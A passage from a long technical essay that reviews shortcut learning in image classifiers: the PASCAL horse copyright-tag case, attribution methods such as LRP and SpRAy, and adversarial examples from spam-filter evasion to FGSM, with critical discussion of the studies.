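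In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), Saleknia and Sabokrou disputed that content was the main cue. Images in the three collections differ in original size, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave them to networks trained to name an image's source dataset. Each network labelled between 746 and 831 of the textures "DataComp". When the researchers shrank all images to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarged them again before training, one network's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9%.

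Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by content without using the dataset labels. They took features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and clustered them into three groups. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of the images, so the researchers concluded that earlier work had greatly overstated the differences in content.

The textures are good evidence that the networks had learned to use resizing traces, but the rest of the case is weaker. Shrinking an image also destroys fine detail in its content, and Liu and He had still obtained 78.4% after reducing images to 64 × 64 pixels, with a hundred times as many training images. Clustering finds only the most prominent groups, so it can miss smaller differences. Captions contain no pixels, so resizing traces can hardly explain an accuracy of 63.8% from captions alone. The networks probably used both content and traces,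 but nobody has settled how much they relied on each.

Such traces can affect ordinary recognition too. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 networks that developers use as sources of ready-made features, much as Donahue and colleagues had used AlexNet. A linear classifier given only these features could often tell how strongly an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized, with accuracy above 80% for some networks. Even with 95% of the image hidden, it could identify the camera's manufacturer better than chance.

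Ramos and colleagues then varied how processing was correlated with the class label. Recognition improved when images of the right class had been processed the same way as the test image, and worsened when images of the wrong classes had been. Such a trace therefore becomes a spurious cue when images of one class come mainly from one source, which is a particular danger with X-rays from different hospitals.

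## A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Some horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 carried a small copyright tag near the bottom edge. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found that one classifier recognised horses largely by this tag. That classifier used engineered features, although people often retell the case as a failure of a neural network. The convolutional network that the group tested alongside it did not rely on the tag.

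The group wanted to measure how much each system used context, meaning whatever surrounds the object in a picture. Researchers had speculated about this throughout the years of the PASCAL contest, but average precision (AP) does not measure it.

### The Fisher vector classifier

The engineered system starts with SIFT descriptors of many overlapping patches and compresses each from 128 numbers to 80. A mixture model, fitted to descriptors from the training images, describes 256 typical kinds of patch. Each kind k has a weight πₖ (how common it is), a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ. For every descriptor l, the program calculates γₖ(l), the probability that l belongs to kind k. It then computes three sorts of entry:

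- weight: (γₖ(l) − πₖ) / √πₖ
- mean: γₖ(l) · (l − μₖ) / (σₖ√πₖ)
- spread: γₖ(l) · ((l − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1) / √(2πₖ)

Suppose a descriptor is the single number 14, and one kind of patch has weight 0.25, mean 10 and spread 2. If the descriptor has a 0.5 probability of belonging to that kind, the entries are 0.5, 2 and 2.12. The program averages each entry over all the descriptors in the image and rescales the result. A linear SVM for each of the 20 categories then turns the vector into a score.

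Averaging discards the positions of the patches. To keep some of this information, the program computes separate Fisher vectors for the whole image, for three strips and for four quarters, and joins all eight into one vector of about 330,000 numbers. Because the bottom left quarter has its own entries, an SVM can give a large weight to a pattern that matters only in that corner.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

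To see what the classifier used, the group applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method produces an attribution map, a picture that scores each pixel by its supposed contribution to a model's output. LRP starts from the model's score for a class, such as "horse". It divides that score among the inputs to the last stage of the calculation, then divides each share among the inputs to the stage before, and continues back to the pixels. The total should stay the same at every stage, which is the conservation rule:

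Σᵢ Rᵢ (one stage) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (the next stage) = the model's score

Here R is the relevance that a unit receives. To divide it, LRP looks at how much each input contributed. If input xᵢ has weight wᵢⱼ in unit j, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼxᵢ, and the unit's total is zⱼ. One of the redistribution formulas is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

If a unit has inputs of 2 and 4 with weights of 3 and −0.5, the inputs contribute 6 and −2, which sum to 4. With a relevance of 10 for the unit and ε set to zero, the first input receives 6/4 × 10 = 15 and the second receives −2/4 × 10 = −5, for a total of 10. The negative score marks the second input as evidence against the class.

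The constant ε prevents enormous scores when the total is close to zero, but it weakens conservation. With ε = 1, the inputs receive 12 and −4, so 2 of the 10 units of relevance disappear.

Researchers originally developed LRP for neural networks, and Lapuschkin and colleagues extended it to Fisher vectors. Their program divides the SVM's score among the entries of the Fisher vector, then divides each entry's share among the descriptors that contributed to it. It spreads each descriptor's share evenly over the pixels of its patch, so the maps are coarser than those for a neural network.

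The group checked the relevance values by replacing regions of images with random content, starting with the regions that had the highest relevance. The classifier's score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order.

### Horses, boats and sheep

The network was close to AlexNet in design. The group compared it with the Fisher vector classifier on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, and measured context with the outside-inside relevance ratio:

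μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the object's box) / (average relevance per pixel inside it)

The ratio includes only positive relevance. A ratio of 1 means that a background pixel contributed as much on average as a pixel in the box. The table shows five categories and the average over all 20.

| Category | AP, Fisher vectors | AP, network | Ratio, Fisher vectors | Ratio, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
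| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Chair | 51.92% | 51.04% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| All 20 categories | 59.99% | 72.12% | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The two systems were almost equally good at finding horses. But on a photograph with the tag, the Fisher classifier's map put nearly all the relevance in the bottom left corner, where the tag was, while the network's map put it on the horse. When the group erased the tag, the network still recognised the horse, but the Fisher classifier no longer did.

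In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) added the opposite test. They pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, and the Fisher classifier labelled it "horse". They also reported that about a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. The paper's supplement traces these images to one online collection of horse pictures.

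The tag appeared about as often in the test images as in the training images, so relying on it raised the test score. The benchmark had been widely used for almost a decade before anyone noticed. Fisher vectors follow a published formula and the SVM is linear, but this didn't expose the problem, because the fault was in what the SVM had learned from the photographs. Anyone who looked closely at enough horse pictures could have seen the tag, but the group suggested that people checking the data had looked at the animals and ignored the corners.

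The ratio would not have revealed the tag either. The Fisher classifier's ratio for horses was 0.40, slightly below its average, because the tag is small and most horse images lack it.

For boats, the ratio did reveal the problem. The Fisher classifier relied on the water below the boat, the shortcut that Torralba and Efros had suspected in 2011 but not tested. Parts of a boat that hid the water counted against the label. Given a picture of a shipwreck on land, the classifier scored "aeroplane" above "boat" because it associated aeroplanes with plain sky in the upper corners. The network still treated the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat.

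Sheep show another limit of the ratio. The Fisher classifier's map highlighted the wool and ignored the animal's shape, but its ratio was low because the wool lies inside the box. The classifier also treated grass as evidence for a sheep and a human face as evidence against one. The network's map followed the sheep's outline, and the group attributed most of the network's 24-point advantage to its use of shape. That explanation is less certain now than in 2016, because later experiments showed that networks trained on ImageNet often favour texture over shape.

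### What the comparison leaves open

It is tempting to conclude that learned features protected the network from the tag, but the two systems differed in other ways too:

- The network had first learned from ImageNet, which includes related categories such as zebras and sorrel horses. The Fisher classifier had only PASCAL images.
- The network received crops of 227 × 227 pixels from images that the group had shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side. The Fisher classifier received images of up to 480 pixels, in which small lettering and the texture of wool are easier to detect.
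- The group fine-tuned the network on PASCAL VOC 2012 but trained the Fisher classifier on the 2007 images, so the network may have encountered the tag less often.

Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the pre-training much of the credit. They thought the network already had good features for horses and mainly had to match them to PASCAL's labels. They also blamed the small, rather uniform training set and the Fisher classifier's division of the image into separate areas, which makes it easy to exploit a cue that always appears in the same place. To isolate the effect of learning the features, researchers would have to train both systems from scratch on the same images at the same resolution.

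The network also relied on a shortcut, which the group missed when they inspected its maps by eye for all 20 categories. They found it in 2019 with a method for sorting large numbers of maps.

### Sorting the maps into strategies

One attribution map concerns one image, and nobody can study thousands of them carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few examples from each group. It works as follows:

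1. The program computes an attribution map for every image of a category.
2. It shrinks all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20.
3. It links each map to its nearest neighbours, which gives a network of similar maps.
4. It estimates from these links how many separate groups there are.
5. A person looks at the groups and judges whether each reflects a sensible strategy.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. The matrix W records the links between maps, and D records the total strength of each map's links. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. Take four maps, with the first linked to the second and the third linked to the fourth. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 connects the second map to the third, they become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The large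 jump after the second value still indicates two groups. (The published analysis used a normalised version of L.)

SpRAy separated four strategies in the Fisher classifier's horse maps. One relied on the horse and its rider, and another on the wooden hurdles at riding events. The other two relied on the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The group already knew about the tag, so finding it was a check on SpRAy.

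The shortcut in the network was a new finding and involved the padding around the photographs. The network accepted only square images, so the group had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue bands, and some of the network's relevance maps for aeroplanes showed high relevance in those bands.

To test whether the network used the filled borders to recognise aeroplanes, the group changed the filling. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most, while sky blue lowered it much less. Filling the borders of other photographs with a uniform, sky-like colour raised their "aeroplane" scores. The network relied very little on context for aeroplanes overall, so the borders were not its main cue, but the developers had introduced this cue themselves when they prepared the images.

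*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger collections by plotting the maps in two dimensions according to their links. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a simpler demonstration, in which half of the images of the digit 0 were red and the rest were white. SpRAy found two groups, one where the model had used colour and one where it had used shape.

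SpRAy still needs a person to recognise a group as suspicious. It also depends on the attribution maps correctly showing what the model used.

### Do attribution maps show what a model has learned?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by controlling how well a watermark predicted the class. They made three versions of a collection of 9,600 cat and dog photos. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

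The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen dog picture as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat picture. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
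| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks scored lower when the watermark stopped predicting the class, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. The second group did equally well on all three tests.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps with five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP with the settings from the horse study. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of how they had trained the network.

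They expressed this as R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor explains. The presence of the watermark in the test image had an R² between 0.45 and 0.67, depending on the attribution method. Whether the watermarks in training were class-linked or balanced had an R² of at most 0.03. The watermark's measured importance was highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones. The networks classified as well as before, but two methods, including a version of LRP, now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. The researchers concluded that the maps mainly reflected how much a feature stood out in the test image.

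This experiment weakens the case for identifying a shortcut directly from a map, but it doesn't reproduce the horse study. Clark and colleagues tested one type of convolutional network and no Fisher vector classifier. They also ignored the sign of the importance scores, so their measure combined evidence for a class with evidence against it.

In the horse study, the copyright tag stood out in the Fisher classifier's map but not in the network's map of the same photograph. If conspicuousness alone determined the maps, the tag should have stood out in both. This comparison is only a hint, because the network received a smaller copy of the photograph and the group used a different redistribution formula to compute the network's map.

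### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

Clark and colleagues knew where the watermark was, but a developer who inspects a new model usually doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

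The researchers first confirmed which models relied on the cue. They gave each model a spurious score, which is the probability that adding the cue to an image of another class switches the model's answer to the class linked with the cue. They counted models above 0.85 as spurious and models below 0.1 as normal.

Adebayo and colleagues then measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with the tag, the spurious models' maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the attribution method. The normal models' maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81, even though those models ignored the tag. A developer who saw a highlighted tag could therefore easily have concluded that a sound model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

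They also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") according to whether they would recommend using them. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. These are the median ratings for the spurious models:

| What participants saw | Not warned about spurious cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
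| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made participants more cautious, but those who had no warning did not clearly reject the spurious models with any explanation method. Among those who were warned, only the participants who saw concept scores clearly rejected them. Concept scores measure how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user supplies, such as "tag", so someone must already suspect the tag.

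*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to compare explanations from spurious and normal models and argued, less pessimistically, that some methods may be effective even when the cue is unknown.

These criticisms don't undermine the finding about the horse classifier, because it doesn't depend on the map. Deleting the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and adding the tag made it classify a car as a horse. Both tests are interventions, in which researchers change one thing in the image and observe the model's output. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues and the comparison of AUROC scores in the watermark experiment work the same way.

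The 2019 supplement also shows that, across the whole horse category, the Fisher classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in images with the tag than in images without it. The network's results hardly differed between the two groups.

However, an intervention requires a hypothesis, and the map gave researchers a reason to try erasing the few letters in the corner. The experiments by Clark and by Adebayo suggest using a map as an easy way to find hypotheses, many of them false, and editing the image to check each one. This will still miss a cue that the map doesn't show or that a person can't recognise in it, such as a slight blur.

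### Shortcuts in features learned without labels

Many newer systems learn their features without category labels, and developers then train small classifiers on those features. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar features to two altered crops of the same photograph. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined such features with an extension of LRP that attributes the similarity of two images to pairs of regions.

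The maps indicated that CLIP's similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks depended partly on a logo in the lower left corner. The group then trained a classifier on CLIP's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original images to 80.5% when the group inserted the logo into every image. Classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost at most 0.3 percentage points.

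SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. In photographs of fish, their features responded to the people in the picture and hardly at all to the fish. On a balanced set of images that all contained people, accuracy at naming the fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins, compared with a fall from 86.2% to 84.2% for an ordinary network trained with labels.

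A medical version of CLIP also responded to text in images. Kauffmann and colleagues used its features to train a classifier that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy. But it gave false positives for 40% of the COVID-negative images from one of the two sources, where written annotations were common. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 25 images.

The group attributed these faults mainly to the training methods and less to quirks in the data. Captions often repeat text that appears in an image, so training a model to match images with captions encourages it to rely on that text. A person in the middle of a photograph is likely to appear in both crops taken from it, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match the crops without using the fish.

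Their claim to have shown such effects "for the first time" needs some qualification. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in models that learn from normal examples and flag anything unusual, and also attributed them more to the structure of the models than to the data.

Kauffmann and colleagues found another such example in factory inspection. One simple detector compared the pixels of each product photograph with those of defect-free products. It missed 4% of defects, and 26% after the group switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs. The new method smoothed away fine pixel noise that had been raising the detector's anomaly scores.

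Classifiers that share features can all inherit the same fault, so the group tried to correct it in CLIP itself by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. The truck classifier's accuracy was then 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% with the logo added.

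## Adversarial examples: a weakness found in the laboratory

Adversarial examples are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see, unlike the copyright tag, the water under the boats and the filled borders, which were visible to anyone who looked in the right place. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and changed the pixel values by tiny amounts so that the network labeled them all "ostrich".

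### How the group found them

According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and his colleagues came across adversarial examples while trying to interpret what networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would change its label, and expected to see the background or the structure of the object change, but the altered images looked the same as the originals. *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), notes on a lecture by Szegedy's co-author Ian Goodfellow, adds that anyone who tried this would suspect a bug in the program.

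In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy recalled that he discovered adversarial examples in 2011 but was too lazy to publish them for "more than a year, or almost two". He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Then Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on several odd properties of networks. Some contributors dropped out, which left a paper mostly about adversarial examples. Szegedy gave the 2011 date from memory. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio as his own earliest written record of the work.

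The paper explains why the result was surprising. A network that classifies new images well should also give the same answer for all images very close to a training image, because a tiny change cannot turn one object into another. To test this, the group chose a wrong label l for an image x and searched for the change r that minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

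The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the program tried different values to find the smallest change that made the network assign the wrong label. The search uses the gradient of the loss, which shows how a slight increase in each pixel would affect the loss. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights instead of the image.

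Szegedy and colleagues measured the distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel. For AlexNet, it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For handwritten digits, a distortion of about 0.06 made a small network misclassify every image. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network got 51% of them right.

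One possible explanation was that each network had overfitted and so had its own accidental weak points. To test this, the group split the training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They made adversarial examples for one network, enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, and tested the other networks on the images. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, misclassified 98% of them, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same strength caused errors on less than 3% of images. The weak points were therefore largely shared, and simple linear classifiers had them too.

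### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was simple arithmetic. Take a linear classifier with the score w · x + b, like the SVMs in the engineered pipeline. An attacker who wants to lower the score can reduce every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and raise every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

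ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute weight. With four pixels and weights of 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4, the absolute weights add up to 1.2. If ε is 0.1, the score falls by 0.12, which is enough to push an image from 0.10 to −0.02 and so change its class.

Each pixel changes by at most ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. The table shows the effect of changing every value by one brightness step (ε = 1/255) when every weight is 0.01 or −0.01.

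| Image | Values | Shift if every change is chosen to lower the score | Typical shift if each change is up or down at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Photograph, 224 × 224, three colours | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 |

Random changes mostly cancel out, which explains why networks tolerate noise much better than an attack of the same size. Comparing the two rows assumes that both classifiers have equally large weights. If training gives smaller weights to a classifier with more pixels, the difference is smaller.

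A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that its designers make it behave in a nearly linear way, because such networks are easier to train. AlexNet's units, for example, leave positive totals unchanged. The group therefore treated the whole network as linear around a given image and attacked it in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image, J is the training loss for a network with weights θ, and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of that effect, so it changes every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. It needs only one gradient calculation per image.

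| Model | Images | ε | Error on altered images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Neural network | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 is visible on a digit, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily. The group changed the classification of a photograph by GoogLeNet, a much larger network, with an ε of 0.007, which nobody could see.

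The success of such a crude attack supports the linear explanation. So does its effect on a linear classifier in a simpler task, telling 3s from 7s, where it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues complained that people had often treated the problem as a flaw specific to deep networks. The linear explanation also accounts for much of the transfer of adversarial examples between models. Goodfellow later illustrated this with two linear classifiers trained on different sets of 3s and 7s. The classifiers had learned similar weights, so the same changes to an image would cause errors in both.

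### Spam filters had the problem first

Biggio and Roli date the start of the field to 2004, ten years earlier than many researchers do. That year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could get past linear spam filters, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek soon did the same. Such a filter gives each word a weight. The attacker misspells the words with the largest weights for spam, or adds words typical of legitimate mail, and the message stays readable. Before 2010, researchers had proposed spreading the weights more evenly so that the attacker would have to change more words.

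That remedy would not have helped with photographs, because someone altering a photograph can change every pixel a little, whereas a spammer has to leave most of the message alone. An attacker who can change only one feature by one unit can shift the score of a classifier with weights of 4, 0, 0 and 0 by 4, but the score of a classifier with four weights of 1 by only 1. An attacker who can change every feature by ε can shift both scores by 4ε.

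Researchers also began to hope that nonlinear classifiers would be safe. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear SVM, and their most aggressive method succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli explain that this attack suited linear classifiers, so its low success rate was little evidence of how well an attack designed for the nonlinear SVM would work. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that earlier work on such attacks had not covered neural networks or most nonlinear SVMs.

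Biggio and colleagues then designed the missing attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper. The attack followed the gradient of the classifier's score and easily evaded PDF detectors based on nonlinear SVMs and neural networks. An attacker without the real detector could train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and use the resulting files against the target. Šrndić and Laskov, two of the co-authors, later used the same approach to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

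The group also attacked images. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes the group's software, gives a version of their example, in which a linear SVM separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The program changes a 3 step by step to lower the SVM's score. It can stop as soon as the SVM classifies the image as a 7, or continue until the SVM does so with higher confidence.

Biggio and colleagues published this work before Szegedy's paper appeared in late 2013. They predicted that following the gradient would lead to errors in neural networks as well as in linear classifiers, that this would work on images, and that attacks would carry over from one model to another. They did not predict that the changes to a photograph could be invisible. They wanted to know how badly an attacker could damage a classifier, so they looked for confident errors within a limit on the total change, while Szegedy and colleagues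 looked for the smallest change that caused any error.

The size of the effect could have been worked out earlier. The formula εmn requires only a linear classifier and a large number of pixels, both of which were common long before 2012. In 2011, Tatu and colleagues had also hinted at the weakness in engineered features by altering photographs until their HOG descriptions matched those of different photographs. But researchers who studied attacks worked mainly on spam and malware, and those who studied image recognition had little reason to consider attackers. Goodfellow adds that, until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary images that another way to cause mistakes was not interesting.

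### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The linear argument explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why the network gives weight to such faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the patterns are real evidence about the label. On this view, photographs of cats and dogs differ in faint ways that people do not notice, and a network trained only for accuracy uses these differences because they help it classify the images.

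They made this precise for two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f is useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is also robust if this remains true after an attacker has chosen the most harmful small change δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a faint pattern has the value 0.1 in every cat picture and −0.1 in every dog picture. It predicts the label perfectly, so it is useful. But if the attacker can shift the value by 0.3, the product y · f falls from 0.1 to −0.2 and the pattern indicates the wrong animal, so it is not robust.

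To test whether networks learn such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network entirely on pictures that looked mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.
2. For each training image, they picked a class at random and altered the image slightly until the network gave that class as its answer.
3. They replaced the correct label with the new class. A person looking at the result might see a dog labelled "cat".
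4. They trained a second network from scratch on these images only, and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The second network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. It should have learned nothing useful if the changes had only exploited errors peculiar to the first network. In a harder version, the researchers relabelled every class as the next one in the list, so that the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with a wrong label. The second network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. The researchers repeated both versions on photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine broad categories.

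| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

By this account, adversarial examples result from shortcuts, because a rule based on faint patterns passes the in-distribution test but fails once someone alters those patterns. The horse classifier's copyright tag came from one collection of pictures, but a faint pattern that really distinguishes cats from dogs may be present wherever people photograph them, so an external test might not reveal the shortcut either.

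The online journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. In one, Gabriel Goh found that the alterations in the random-label version had slightly strengthened robust features of the new class, and that these features alone allowed a classifier to do better than chance. Goh did not find this effect in the version with shifted labels, so that version's lower score of 43.7% is the stronger evidence.

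Eric Wallace trained a network on unaltered images, using another model's wrong predictions as labels, and it too did well above chance on correctly labelled images. A model's errors carry information about what it has learned, so the results of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues may be partly due to the second network learning from the first.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A network trained on these examples with the wrong labels learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Some adversarial examples therefore result only from flaws in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in their response, since they had claimed only that faint but useful patterns exist and explain much of the problem, including why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

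Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how useful the patterns are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested the patterns with networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Patterns that had helped ordinary classifiers were largely useless to these networks, while robust features remained useful. They concluded that the faint patterns are closer to shortcuts specific to one way of training than to general facts about the objects. This weakens the claim that the patterns are good evidence, but supports comparing them with other shortcuts.

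### Were engineered features safer?

HOG might resist such attacks, since summing over whole cells could average out a faint pattern of pixel changes. But its contrast normalisation could also make it vulnerable, by turning a change of a few brightness steps into the strongest edge in a patch of plain sky.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, 2026) tested whether images altered to fool a network would also fool classifiers that use HOG. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64 pixels and trained VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, to classify them. They then altered the images to fool VGG16, changing each value by at most 4/255, and used them to test four standard classifiers trained on HOG features of the unaltered images. They tried several HOG settings, including different cell and block sizes.

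With FGSM, the HOG classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy. AlexNet lost 14.4% on the same images. Hsain and colleagues concluded that HOG gives no inherent protection and that the vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems.

The experiment has serious weaknesses. It used one dataset and one source network, and the researchers did not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary. They also appear to have tested the classifiers on altered copies of their own training images, because they altered the full training set and trained the final classifiers on the full original data. For one HOG setting, the table compares those scores with the cross-validation accuracy of the same types of classifier, which is measured on images held back from training.

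| Classifier | Unaltered images | Images altered with FGSM | Unaltered images, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear SVM | 42.0% | 27.4% | 41.3% |
| Kernel (nonlinear) SVM | 74.3% | 31.0% | 33.4% |

The attack cut the kernel SVM's accuracy on its training images from 74.3% to 31.0%, but the SVM gets only 33.4% of new images right without any attack. Most of the fall may come from changing the training images enough that having memorised them no longer helps. The nearest-neighbour classifier did better on attacked training images than on ordinary new ones.

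The linear SVM gives the most reliable evidence, because its accuracy was nearly the same on training images and new ones. It lost 14.6 percentage points under attack. AlexNet lost 13 points, falling from about 90% to 77%. However, the 90% matches its accuracy on training images, and it classified 84% of new images correctly. The two losses were about equal in points, but the SVM's was more than twice as large in proportion to its original accuracy.

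Another figure casts doubt on the size of the changes. To check that the changes were hard to see, Hsain and colleagues compared original images with images altered by up to 8/255 and reported a cosine similarity of 0.83. Identical images have a similarity of 1, and changes that small could produce a similarity that low only in pictures that were almost black. Either the researchers calculated the similarity from something other than ordinary pixel values, or the changes were larger than they intended.

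They also tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps instead of FGSM's single large one. PGD cut VGG16's accuracy from 98% to about 1%, compared with 18% for FGSM, but it did less damage than FGSM to every HOG classifier at every setting. Hsain and colleagues suggested that PGD exploits details of VGG16 that HOG does not preserve. However, PGD also did less damage to AlexNet, which had 83% accuracy after PGD and 77% after FGSM, so HOG may not be the reason.

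Larger normalisation blocks made the kernel SVM more robust to FGSM. It kept 42% of its accuracy when HOG normalised each cell on its own, and 69% when HOG used blocks of 3 × 3 cells. Hsain and colleagues attributed the improvement to averaging over a wider area. The improvement also fits the concern about plain patches, because a larger block is more likely to contain a real edge that outweighs the faint ones.

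*Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks* (Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw, 2023) describes a system that uses SIFT and HOG features to recognise both whole birds and their parts. The paper reports that the system did better than several deep networks on adversarial images of 200 kinds of bird, by between 1.36% and 49.22%. This result also seems to favour engineered features, but a system that survives attacks made for other models may still fail against one made for it. The PDF detector, which resisted all but 0.025% of attacks, seemed safe until somebody designed an attack for it.

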